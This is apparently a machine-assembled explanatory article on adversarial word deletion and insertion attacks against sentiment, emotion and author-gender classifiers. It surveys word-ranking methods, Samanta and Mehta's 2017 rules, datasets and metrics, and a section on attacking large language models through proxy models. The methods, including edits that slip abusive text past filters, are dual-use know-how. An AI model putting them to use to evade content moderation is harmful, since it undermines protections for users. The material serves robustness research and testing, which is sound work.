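# Word deletion and insertion attacks on sentiment, emotion and author-gender classifiers

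## What does it mean to attack a text classifier by deleting or inserting words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of writing. Companies use them to sort product reviews into positive and negative, catch abusive comments, and guess traits of writers. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled examples. Small, deliberate changes to the input can make these networks give wrong answers. Researchers found this first with images and then with text. They call the altered input an adversarial example, the procedure that produces it an attack, and the model under attack the victim classifier. The attacks discussed here delete whole words, insert them, or do both.

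People attack text classifiers for different reasons. Some are commercial. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, note that some apps turn the sentiment of customer reviews into recommendation scores, so a seller could alter real comments to smear a competitor or promote shoddy goods. Others may want to get abuse past a filter. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, an early attack on film-review and author-gender classifiers, mention earlier work that got toxic comments through by adding punctuation, though human readers could easily spot the changes. A more sympathetic attacker is someone who objects to author profiling, which predicts a writer's gender, age or other traits from the writing, and who might edit a post before publishing it. Developers also attack their own models to find out how badly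 the models can fail.

### From words to a label

To classify the review "The film was slow but really moving," a neural classifier splits it into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The layers above combine these embeddings into one score per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The label is the class with the highest probability.

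Suppose, with invented numbers, that the review scores 1.5 for positive and 0.5 for negative. The probability of positive is then e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.73. If deleting "really" lowers the positive score to 0.3 and leaves the negative score unchanged, the probability of positive drops to about 0.45 and the label becomes negative, although few readers would change their mind about the review. The attacker only has to push the probability below 0.5, not make the model confident in the wrong label, so texts that start near 0.5 are easy targets. With six emotions, the label changes when another emotion becomes more probable than the correct one, even if the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.40.

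### Three edits

A word deletion removes one whole word and leaves the rest in order, as when "really" is cut from "The film was slow but really moving." A word insertion adds a whole word and keeps all the original ones, as in "The film was rather slow but really moving." A word substitution replaces one word with another, such as "moving" with "touching", and is equivalent to a deletion plus an insertion at the same spot. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, with each substitution counted as a single edit.

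Most of the literature is about substitution. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, found replacement to be the most common change in the attacks they surveyed, ahead of insertion, deletion, reordering and merging. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, likewise complained that researchers had done little work on insertion and removal. One probable reason is that replacing a word with a synonym is more likely to preserve the meaning than deleting or inserting a word.

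### The attack as a search problem

The attacker starts with a text x that the classifier F labels correctly, so F(x) = y, where y is the correct label. The attacker then looks for an edited text x′ such that F(x′) ≠ y, with the difference between x and x′ below some limit. Without a limit the task is trivial, because inserting every word of a second text and deleting every word of the first turns any text into any other. Ni and colleagues use this fact in a proof about their own method.

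Roth and colleagues break the search for an attack into four parts: a goal, a set of permitted edits, a method for choosing among them, and constraints that the result must satisfy. The goal can be any wrong label (untargeted) or one particular wrong label (targeted). These are the same for a positive/negative classifier, which has only one wrong label for each text, but an emotion classifier has several, and turning "joy" into "anger" specifically is harder than turning it into any wrong label at all.

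Most of the difficulty comes from label preservation, the requirement that the correct label of x′ still be y. Image pixels can be changed too slightly for the eye to notice, as Samanta and Mehta point out, but a reader can notice even a single word. Inserting "never" into the example gives "The film was slow but never really moving." A classifier that now labels the sentence negative is correct, even though adding "never" takes one edit, the same as adding "rather". Because edit distance can't distinguish these two cases, human readers have to judge whether published attacks preserve the label. Author gender is different because the correct label is a fact about the writer, which no edit to the text can change.

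### What the attacker can get at

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's output would change if a word's embedding moved slightly, so it gives a quick estimate of which words matter. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to work within this limit. The attacker can query the target repeatedly and adjust the text after each output, or train a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the same edits fool the target.

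A black-box attack also depends heavily on what the classifier returns. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can see that a deletion lowered "positive" from 0.73 to 0.60 and keep editing from there, whereas an attacker who gets only a label sees no change until the prediction flips. Wang and colleagues report that white-box attacks usually perform better, as one would expect. But white-box access is realistic mainly for developers testing their own models, and a stranger trying to get past a company's filter will rarely have it. White-box results are therefore better read as a stress test than as a forecast of what outsiders can do.

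### Four datasets

Film reviews have been the standard testing ground for sentiment attacks. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which researchers usually call IMDB after the website that the reviews come from, has 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive and half negative. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. According to the release notes in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, four stars or fewer out of ten means negative and seven or more means positive. The compilers left out the ratings in between. They also made sure that the training and test reviews cover different films, so that a model gains little by memorising titles and actors. The gap in the middle of the scale matters for attacks: the lukewarm reviews, whose verdict one extra adverb might really tip, are mostly absent. (Samanta and Mehta give 45,000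 reviews for each half of the dataset, which cannot be right for a release with 50,000 labelled reviews in all.)

SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from film reviews that human annotators labeled positive or negative. Ni and colleagues used a version with 9,613 sentences. An attacker has far fewer words to work with than in an IMDB review, which can run to several paragraphs.

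Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "emotion"* describes the Emotion dataset as 20,000 English Twitter messages, split into 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Each message is labelled sadness, joy, love, anger, fear or surprise. For example, one that begins "im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself" is labelled sadness. The card cites *CARER*, by Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018), as the source of the data. They collected tweets using 339 hashtags such as #depressed and #fun, treated the hashtag at the end of each tweet as its true emotion, and replaced it with a neutral placeholder. They call these labels noisy. One of their test messages, "damn what a night", is labelled joy, but a reader could not be sure of that from the words alone, even before anybody edited them. *CARER* describes eight emotions, including trust, disgust and anticipation but not love, so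 the 20,000 messages are not exactly the collection it reports on, though the labelling method is presumably the same.

The usual data for author gender come from CrowdFlower, a company that passed small tasks to online workers. *A Hybrid Model for Role-related User Classification on Twitter* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) started from the 20,050 rows of CrowdFlower's dataset, which are labelled male, female or brand (an account that belongs to an organisation), apart from some that are blank or unknown. According to *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research* (2017), three workers judged each profile, and CrowdFlower computed a confidence score for the result. The label "female" therefore means that workers judged the profile's owner to be a woman, not that the owner said so. The workers could also use details such as the display name, while a text classifier has only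 the words.

Researchers filter this dataset differently, so results from different papers may not cover the same users. Samanta and Mehta kept 10,020 rows with a confidence score of 1 and joined each tweet to the user's profile description. Li and colleagues had 12,991 users left at the same threshold after removing duplicates and unknowns. They probably had more because they kept brand accounts, which they needed for their three-way task.

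### The victim models

A convolutional network slides small filters along the text, each of which responds to some pattern in a few neighbouring words. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates a running memory after each one. A BERT-type encoder computes each word's representation from all the words around it. Its developers first train it as a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from their context, and then adapt it to the task with labelled examples. A large language model produces text in reply to a prompt, so a user can describe the labels and ask it to choose one without training anything.

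A classifier's name in a paper does not always match its architecture. Ni and colleagues attack a model they call TextCNN, which should be a convolutional network, but they describe it as an embedding layer followed by a 128-unit LSTM layer. If that description is correct, their TextCNN results are for an LSTM. Before any attack, the model's accuracy was 93% on Emotion, 83% on SST-2 and 88% on IMDB, compared with 97%, 91% and 93% for their BERT-type classifiers.

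### How to measure an attack

Say that a classifier gets 90 of 100 test texts right, and that an attack flips 45 of those 90. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into wrong ones, so it is 45/90, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is the classifier's accuracy on the edited test set. Here 45 of the 100 texts still get the correct label, which makes 45%. As long as the attacker leaves alone the ten texts that the classifier had wrong from the start, the two measures are tied together:

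accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

or 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. It is worth having both. A worse classifier that starts at 60% and loses half of its correct answers ends at 30%, and the success rate is still 50%.

Papers also define success rate differently. Dividing the same 45 flips by all 100 texts would give a success rate of 45%. Ni and colleagues define it as the percentage of adversarial examples that succeed against the victim, which leaves the denominator unclear. The choice of denominator hardly matters for a classifier that was 97% accurate before the attack, but it would matter a lot for one that was 63% accurate.

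The share of words changed measures how much a successful attack alters a text. It is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the text, and Ni and colleagues count each insertion, removal or replacement as one edit. Two edits are 10% of a 20-word tweet but 1% of a 200-word review, so a low percentage on IMDB reviews may still mean more edits than a high percentage on Emotion tweets.

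The semantic similarity score is an automatic estimate of how close the edited text is in meaning to the original. Software turns each text into a vector, u for one and v for the other, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Ni and colleagues get their vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a pre-trained model for whole sentences, whereas Samanta and Mehta used the language toolkit spaCy, so a score of 0.92 in one paper is not necessarily equivalent to 0.92 in the other. Samanta and Mehta also calculate similarity only for texts whose predicted label their attack changed. That is reasonable, but an attack that stops early on difficult texts can get a higher average than one that keeps editing them until the label changes.

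Even a very high similarity score is weak evidence that the edit preserved the text's true label. Roth and colleagues warn that a word's nearest neighbours in an ordinary embedding space can include its opposite, such as "slow" for "fast", because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. Sentence encoders use more of the context, but a measure of general similarity will still tend to give a high score to "slow but really moving" and "slow but never really moving", which differ by one word.

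## How are the words that matter most to a prediction found?

An attacker who may delete any of the words in a 20-word tweet has 2^20 possible texts to choose from, or about a million. If the attacker may instead replace each word with any of ten others, there are 11^20 − 1 possibilities, or about 7 × 10^20, by a formula in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), which compares search algorithms for text attacks. That is far too many to try, so many attacks start by giving every word a word importance score, which measures how much the word contributes to the victim classifier's current prediction, and then edit the highest-scoring words first.

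### Removing one word at a time

The simplest score is leave-one-out. The attacker deletes a word, sends the remaining text to the classifier, notes how far the probability of the correct label y has fallen, and puts the word back before trying the next:

score(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

An attacker can score each word by deleting it and measuring how much the probability of the predicted label falls. A classifier gave the review "The film was slow but really moving" a 0.73 probability of being positive, which fell to 0.45 without "really", so "really" scores 0.28. If deleting "slow" raised the probability to 0.90, "slow" would score −0.17, and the attacker should leave it in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), an attack that replaces and inserts words, ranks words this way. The attacker has to see the classifier's probabilities and needs n + 1 queries for a text of n words,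 one for the original and one for each shortened version. If the attack permits deletions, each shortened version is also an attempt at it, and the attacker can stop as soon as one changes the label.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had used the same idea to explain predictions. They measured the relative change in L = −log p(y | x):

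score(i) = (L(x without word i) − L(x)) / L(x)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky print the formula with the opposite sign, but their tables only make sense this way round. In a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", their LSTM gave "bonehead" a score of −0.82, because it gave the right label a higher probability without the word. Within one text, this formula and the plain difference rank the words in the same order, since both depend only on the probability after the deletion. Comparing scores between models is riskier. "Masterpiece" scored 104 with their best LSTM and 3.3 with a simpler recurrent network. They attribute such gaps to the LSTM's better focus on sentiment words, but dividing by L(x) also inflates the scores of whichever model was more confident before the deletion.

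### A bonus for changing the label

Samanta and Mehta use a score with two cases:

- if the label stays y: score(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)
- if the label changes to y′: score(i) = p(y | x) + p(y′ | x without word i)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.80 probability of being positive, and this falls to 0.30 when the attacker removes "superb". The plain difference is 0.50. But the label has changed to negative, which now has a probability of 0.70, so the second case applies and the score is 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. With two classes, p(negative) is 1 − p(positive), so the second case always adds exactly 1 to the plain difference. Words whose removal changes the label therefore always rank above all other words.

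With two classes, the words whose deletion changes the label would rank first even without the extra 1. Deleting one of them leaves the correct label's probability below 0.5, while deleting any other word leaves it above 0.5, so the plain difference is already larger for the words that change the label. The extra 1 only matters if the attacker compares scores with a fixed threshold.

With three or more classes, the bonus can change how the words rank. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, uses a smaller bonus. When the label changes, it adds the rise in the new label's probability. For "superb", that gives 0.50 + (0.70 − 0.20) = 1.00. The table applies all three scores to an invented message whose correct label is joy.

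| | Joy | Love | Surprise | Plain difference | Samanta and Mehta | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | | |
| Without word A | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Without word B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only Samanta and Mehta's score ranks A first. This ranking is clearly right for an attacker who deletes words, since deleting A is enough to change the label. It is less clearly right for an attacker who replaces words with synonyms, because a synonym for A may restore most of the lost 0.03.

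Jin and colleagues also drop very common words such as "the", "when" and "none" from the ranking to avoid breaking the grammar. Leaving "none" unchanged also avoids some edits that would reverse the meaning.

### Logits and placeholders

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, change leave-one-out in two ways. They use the correct label's logit in place of its probability, and they put BERT's mask token where the word was instead of closing the gap:

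score(i) = logit(y | x) − logit(y | x with word i masked)

Logits help when the classifier is nearly certain. If the gap between the two logits shrinks from 8 to 6, the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975, and a service that rounds to two decimals would show no change. But scoring words by the drop in the correct label's logit can rank them wrongly, because it ignores the other label's logit. Suppose a review has logits of 1.5 for positive and 0.5 for negative. Masking one word lowers the positive logit to 1.0, which brings the probability of positive down to 0.62. Masking another leaves the positive logit alone but raises the negative one to 1.3, and the probability falls to 0.55. The second word matters more, yet its score is 0 and the first word's is 0.5. This score also requires access to the logits, because an attacker who sees only probabilities can work out the differences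 between logits but not the logits themselves.

Deleting a word can damage the sentence, which is the reason to use a placeholder instead. Without "slow", the example becomes "The film was but really moving", and some of the change in probability may come from the broken grammar. A placeholder keeps the other words in their positions, although a text with a marker in the middle is not natural input either. A classifier without a mask token can use its marker for unknown words, and *BeamAttack* (2023) combines such a marker with Jin and colleagues' formula. The choice between deletion and a placeholder seems to matter little in practice. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp business reviews with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. They succeeded on 54.3% of texts when they ranked words by deletion and 55.3% when they used the unknown-word marker. Both methods needed n queries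 for the ranking.

### The gradient shortcut

A query for every word takes a long time when reviews run to several paragraphs. For long texts Samanta and Mehta replace the deletions with a gradient:

score(i) = −∂J / ∂wᵢ

J is the loss that training minimises, typically −log p(y | x), and wᵢ is the classifier's input for word i. A word scores high if making wᵢ slightly larger would make the correct label more probable. Scoring every word takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is, but the attacker needs the model's weights.

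If the inputs are word counts, as Samanta and Mehta describe theirs, each word's gradient is a single number. If they are embeddings, the gradient is a vector, which the attacker must reduce to one number. Yoo and colleagues use the vector's length, which is never negative, so a word that counts against the correct label can rank as high as one that supports it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding keeps the sign and estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes linearly.

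Li, Monroe and Jurafsky consider that assumption too strong, and removing a whole word is not a small step. Yoo and colleagues' results support them. Ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with an unknown-word marker did at least as well as ranking by gradient in 12 of their 15 comparisons. With the Yelp classifier and substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, deletion reached 91.9% and gradients 77.6%. An attacker without access to the weights can therefore rank words about as well, but more slowly.

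### Redundant words, LIME and SHAP

Leave-one-out has a blind spot. Imagine a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", with these probabilities of positive:

| Words left in the review | p(positive) |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Only one of them | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

Each of the two words scores only 0.05 when removed alone, because the other still supports the label. An attacker relying on these scores might therefore overlook the pair, even though removing both words would change the label. To find such a pair, the attacker has to remove several words at once.

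LIME does this at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain the predictions of any classifier. It makes N versions of the text with random sets of words missing, sends them to the classifier, and fits a linear model g to the answers by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if version z still contains word i and 0 if not, and f(z) is the classifier's probability for the label. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to versions closer to the original text x, where D is a distance between texts and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. The fitted wᵢ is the score of word i. For text, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one and limits the number of non-zero scores.

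The attacker sets N, the number of altered copies of the text that LIME samples. N does not have to increase with the length of the text, and Ribeiro and colleagues use 5,000 in one example. LIME can also work without probabilities, with f(z) set to 1 or 0 according to the predicted label, whereas leave-one-out provides almost no information when only labels are available.

A linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting it to logits instead, which avoids the problem but makes the scores harder to relate to the final decision. Random sampling is another weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues say the weights make LIME fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) presents evidence that the sampling makes the explanations statistically uncertain. An attacker can probably tolerate some noise, since a word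 misplaced in the ranking leads to an unnecessary edit or two.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A word's score is the average change in the prediction when that word joins a set S of the other words:

score(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with word i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every possible S, and the factor in front gives every order of adding the words equal weight. In the example, "superb" adds 0.45 if it comes before "wonderful" and 0.05 if it comes after, so each word scores the average, 0.25. Together they account for the whole drop from 0.90 to 0.40. An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the words, so SHAP software usually estimates the scores from far fewer predictions.

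| Score | What the attacker must see | Queries for n words | For a 200-word review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, deleting or masking | Probabilities or logits | n + 1 | 201 |
| Gradient | The model's weights | One forward and one backward pass | The same |
| LIME | Probabilities or labels | N, set by the user | 5,000 if N = 5,000 |
| SHAP, exact | Probabilities | 2^n | About 1.6 × 10^60 |
| SHAP, estimated | Probabilities | Set by the user | Depends on the setting |

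LIME's extra queries do not always improve the attack. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, tried LIME and logit scores in a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts as candidates at once. Against a BERT fact-checking classifier, both versions succeeded every time and LIME's edits got slightly better quality scores, but the attack took 5,520 queries per text with LIME and 733 with logits. Against a BERT rumour detector, LIME needed almost three times as many queries and succeeded on 70% of texts, compared with 90% with logits. For their main runs, Fazla and colleagues cut N from 5,000 to 500, which seemed to do little harm on short texts.

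### Scores change after every edit

After the attacker deletes "superb", the score of "wonderful" rises from 0.05 to 0.45. An attack that ranks the words only once still uses the old score of 0.05, and may go on to edit words that hardly matter. Scoring the remaining words again before each deletion solves this, but deleting three words from a 20-word text then takes 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 trial deletions instead of 20.

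Yoo and colleagues compared a fixed ranking with a greedy search that reconsiders every position after each edit. The number of queries grows in proportion to the text's length with a fixed ranking, and to the square of the length with the greedy search. In attacks on BERT using HowNet substitutes, the greedy search raised the success rate on single sentences from film reviews from 53.6% to 78.6%, and the average number of queries from 59 to 214. On the longer Yelp reviews, it gained only 1.3 percentage points and used ten times as many queries. Again, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the greedy search also tries the actual substitutes instead of relying on the effect of deleting a word. Still, it supports their advice to use a fixed ranking for long texts and a more thorough search for short ones.

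### Does the ranking beat picking words at random?

Jin and colleagues repeated their attack on BERT, changing the same share of words but choosing them at random instead of ranking them by importance. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% without it. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In 12 of their 15 comparisons, ranking by deletion beat random order by less than five percentage points, if at all, and the largest gap was about 20.

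The two results can be reconciled because Jin and colleagues gave the random version a fixed number of edits, while Yoo and colleagues let it continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. With enough edits, a random order reaches the important words too. Ranking the words probably helps mainly by reducing the number of changes the attacker needs, which matters because each extra change could alter the text's true label.

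### Ranking words with a smaller model

Scoring is most demanding when the victim is a large language model, because each query takes longer and gradients need a lot of graphics memory. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) instead took the ranking from a small proxy model, which requires no queries to the language model. Their proxies were Polish BERT-type classifiers fine-tuned on product reviews, other online reviews, contract clauses and tweets that might contain cyberbullying. When they edited up to ten of the words that the proxy relied on most, some of the answers from three open language models changed.

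BERT-type models often split a word into pieces, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues averaged the scores of each word's pieces and ignored punctuation. Averaging can hide an important piece. If a word has four pieces and only one matters, the word gets a quarter of that piece's score. For the final ranking they used SHAP, at its software's default settings, with a Polish version of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model. On product reviews, edits guided by SHAP changed an average of 25% of this classifier's initially correct predictions, compared with 10% for plain gradients. But with another proxy model, PolBERT, a method that combines gradients with the model's attention weights did as well as SHAP or better on all five test sets.

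They also edited random words as a baseline. SHAP clearly beat this baseline on the small classifiers, while plain gradients roughly matched it. But they plotted no random baseline for the language models, so it is hard to tell how many of those models' errors came from the ranking and how many would have come from editing any words. None of their ten kinds of edit deleted whole words. Seven changed characters, for example by imitating typing errors, and the other three split a word with a space, made a common Polish spelling mistake or substituted a related word.

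A proxy's ranking is also only a guess at which words the victim relies on, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge. Finished attacks that fool one classifier often fail on another. When Jin and colleagues tested a second classifier on IMDB reviews that had fooled the first, it labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. A ranking probably transfers better than a finished attack, since two sentiment classifiers can both depend on "superb" even if different replacements fool them.

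## How did the 2017 attack on film-review and author-gender classifiers work?

After ranking which words to edit first, an attacker still has to decide how to edit them. In 2017 two groups published attacks that mixed deletions, insertions and altered words. A team at Renmin University of China made its edits largely by hand. Samanta and Mehta, at IBM's research laboratory in India, read that work and tried to choose edits with a few rules that a program could apply to a whole test set.

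### Edits composed by hand

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, first tried the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers that slightly changes every input value in the direction that raises the loss. It changed the label of a short text about a Suzuki motorcycle from "means of transportation" to "company", but turned the text into an unreadable string of letters. They concluded that attacks on text need to make more selective edits.

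The attack's main target was a convolutional network that works on single characters and sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as company, building and film. The researchers found the 50 characters with the largest gradients in each training text and called a word "hot" if it contained at least three of them. An attacker who wants a particular label can insert the most common hot phrases from that class. For buildings, the most common was "historic". The hot phrases in the text under attack show where to edit.

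Adding "historic" to an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the classifier's label from company (99.7% confidence) to building (88.6%). When one phrase was not enough, Liang and colleagues combined several in a new sentence, which could be a real fact from the web or a made-up claim that a reader could not easily disprove. The classifier labeled an entry on a light aircraft as a film, with 90.2% confidence, after they added a sentence saying that the plane had appeared in a romantic movie by Cameron Crowe. A reader would still classify the entry as an aircraft, but would believe something false about it.

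The researchers were more cautious about removal, and took out only supporting words, such as inessential adjectives. Cutting "British" from the description of a television series lowered the network's confidence in "film" from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the label. They also misspelt words, and changing "film" to "flim" switched the label from "film" to "company". In one case, a removal, an insertion and a misspelling each failed to change the label alone, but succeeded together.

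The 2017 attack also targeted a word-level network trained on film reviews. One review praised *Spider-Man* as better than the blockbusters of the previous summer. Inserting "boring" before "summer" changed the network's classification from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative, even though "boring" applies to the earlier films and the review still praises *Spider-Man*.

The 2018 conference version of *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* lists 26 attacks on encyclopedia entries, each meant to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. All of them succeeded, with an average of 2.5 inserted phrases, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals. Six needed only insertions, and one needed only a single removal. In the same paper, 23 students each classified 20 texts, half of them altered. They got 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts right. They marked 240 places as suspicious,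 but only 12 of those marks matched any of the 594 real changes.

That is good evidence that the edits preserved the labels, but a person had spent about 15 minutes on each text. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes human effort and leave automation to future work. Their readers' judgments therefore don't show that a program editing without supervision would also preserve the labels.

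### Four rules

Samanta and Mehta wrote such a program. It asks the classifier for its label, scores every word in the text, and ranks the words from the highest score to the lowest. Then it goes down the list and makes one edit per word:

1. If the word is an adverb with a high score, delete it.
2. Otherwise, build a pool of candidate words and pick the one that supports the current label least.
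3. If the word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate in front of the word.
4. In every other case, replace the word with the candidate.

The program checks the label after each edit and stops as soon as the label changes. It is a greedy search with a fixed ranking, so it never undoes an edit or rescores the words. Samanta and Mehta don't specify how high an adverb's score must be for deletion, beyond "considerably high".

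The attack targets adverbs because they mostly add emphasis, and a sentence usually stays grammatical with or without them. This rule works well for "really" in "The film was slow but really moving", but it depends only on a word's part of speech, not its meaning. "Never" and "hardly" are also adverbs, so the rule allows deleting "never" from "never dull" or inserting "hardly" before "moving", and either change reverses the opinion.

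Their example of an insertion adds "extremely" to "The movie was fair." They say the original could be mild praise or mild criticism, but "The movie was extremely fair" means that the film was poor. If the classifier gives "extremely" little weight, it keeps its old label, which is now wrong. This is a real kind of failure, but their program can't find it because it keeps editing until the classifier's label changes.

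### Where the new words come from

The candidate pool has three sources. Synonyms are the obvious one: "nice" or "decent" for "good".

The attack also uses typing errors that produce real words, such as "god" or "goods" for "good". Samanta and Mehta exclude other misspellings because readers notice them and spell checkers catch them. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, instead misspell important words so that the classifier doesn't find them in its vocabulary and treats them as unknown. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a word-level LSTM by an average of 68%. Readers can usually guess that "herat" means "heart". A typing error that produces a real word gets past the spell checker but may change the sentence's meaning.

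The genre keywords are the most original part. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy and an insult to a horror film, but a classifier trained on all genres together learns one overall association for the word. For a review with the current label i and the genre k, the program therefore adds these words to the pool:

δⱼ ∩ δᵢ,ₖ

Here δⱼ is the set of words typical of the other label, j, across all genres, and δᵢ,ₖ is the set typical of label i within genre k. A word is typical of a label if it is frequent in reviews with that label and rare in the rest, although Samanta and Mehta give no cut-off.

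Suppose that "ridiculous" appears mostly in negative reviews overall, but mostly in positive reviews of comedies. The program can insert it into a positive review of a comedy. A reader who knows the genre should still see praise, while the classifier treats the word as evidence of a negative review. The insertion can therefore change the classifier's label without changing the reader's judgment. The weakness is that the sets come from word counts, and a word can be common in positive reviews of comedies without being a compliment in the sentence where the program puts it.

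A genre keyword may replace only a word of the same part of speech. The insertions probably depend on these keywords too, because the program inserts only adverbs, and only before adjectives, whose synonyms are normally other adjectives.

### The test on film reviews

Samanta and Mehta used the web address supplied with each review in the IMDB release to look up the film's genre, and kept only reviews of action films, comedies and dramas. They report 45,000 reviews in each half of the dataset, but Stanford's release has 25,000. They don't say how many reviews were left after they selected the genres, so the number of texts behind their percentages is unknown.

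The film-review classifier was a convolutional network whose input was the number of times each word occurs in the review. Its accuracy before the attack was 74.53%. That is poor for IMDB, where linear classifiers using word counts had reached about 88% by 2011. A weak classifier probably has more texts close to the boundary between the labels, where one or two edits are enough to change the predicted label.

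Samanta and Mehta compared their attack with a method they call TextFool, after a code repository that follows the ideas of Liang's team and mostly swaps in synonyms and typing errors. (TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is a different, later attack.) The table shows Samanta and Mehta's results on both datasets, where "Changed" is the share of texts whose predicted label the attack changed.

| | IMDB, TextFool | IMDB, no genre keywords | IMDB, genre keywords | Gender, TextFool | Gender, the four rules |
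|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 74.53% | 74.53% | 74.53% | 63.43% | 63.43% |
| Accuracy under attack | 74.13% | 57.31% | 32.55% | 63.23% | 50.10% |
| Changed | 0.64% | 42.76% | 90.64% | 0.03 (unit unclear) | 58.53% |
| Semantic similarity score | not given | 0.9732 | 0.9164 | 0.99 | 0.972 |
| After retraining, original texts | 68.14% | 78.81% | 78.00% | 61.82% | 61.68% |
| After retraining, edited texts | 68.08% | 78.21% | 78.46% | 61.34% | 60.07% |

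Genre keywords more than doubled the share of changed predictions. With them, the attack also changed more predictions for any given number of edits, according to a graph in the paper. The average similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.92, but part of that fall may come from harder reviews, whose predictions the attack could change only with the keywords.

The TextFool figures provide very little evidence about the Chinese team's method. Samanta and Mehta found the published description of its heuristics incomplete, so they built their own version as well as they could, and they warn that it may not be exact. They therefore compared their rules with an automatic imitation of a method that had depended on human judgement, and a program has no good way of inventing a plausible sentence about Cameron Crowe.

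### Why accuracy fell less than the changes suggest

The attack changed 90.64% of the predictions when it used genre keywords, but the classifier still got 32.55% of the edited reviews right. If the attack had changed 90.64% of the correct predictions and none of the wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen to 7%.

The program starts from whatever label the classifier predicts, without checking whether it is correct, and edits the text until that label changes. With two classes, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. The attack must have corrected many predictions this way, since it changed 90.64% of them and only 74.53% were correct to begin with.

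Samanta and Mehta don't calculate the size of this effect, but it can be worked out from their figures. Let a be the original accuracy and f the share of changed predictions. If the changes hit correct and wrong predictions equally often, then

accuracy under attack = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

The first term is the share of predictions that were correct and stay correct after the attack, and the second is the share that were wrong and become correct. For IMDB with genre keywords, this gives 0.7453 × 0.0936 + 0.2547 × 0.9064, or about 30%, which is close to the reported 32.55%.

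The split can also be calculated without assuming that the changes are spread evenly. Let u be the share of all texts whose classification went from right to wrong, and v the share that went from wrong to right. Then u + v = 90.64% and u − v = 74.53% − 32.55% = 41.98%, so u is 66.31% and v is 24.33%. The attack success rate, which counts only initially correct predictions, is 66.31/74.53, or 89%. The next table shows the same calculation for the other two experiments. Its last three columns are derived from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

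| | Reported accuracy under attack | With evenly spread changes | Attack success rate | Accuracy if the attacker had left wrong predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genre keywords | 32.55% | 30.1% | 89% | 8.2% |
| IMDB, no genre keywords | 57.31% | 53.6% | 40% | 44.5% |
| Author gender | 50.10% | 47.7% | 57% | 27.5% |

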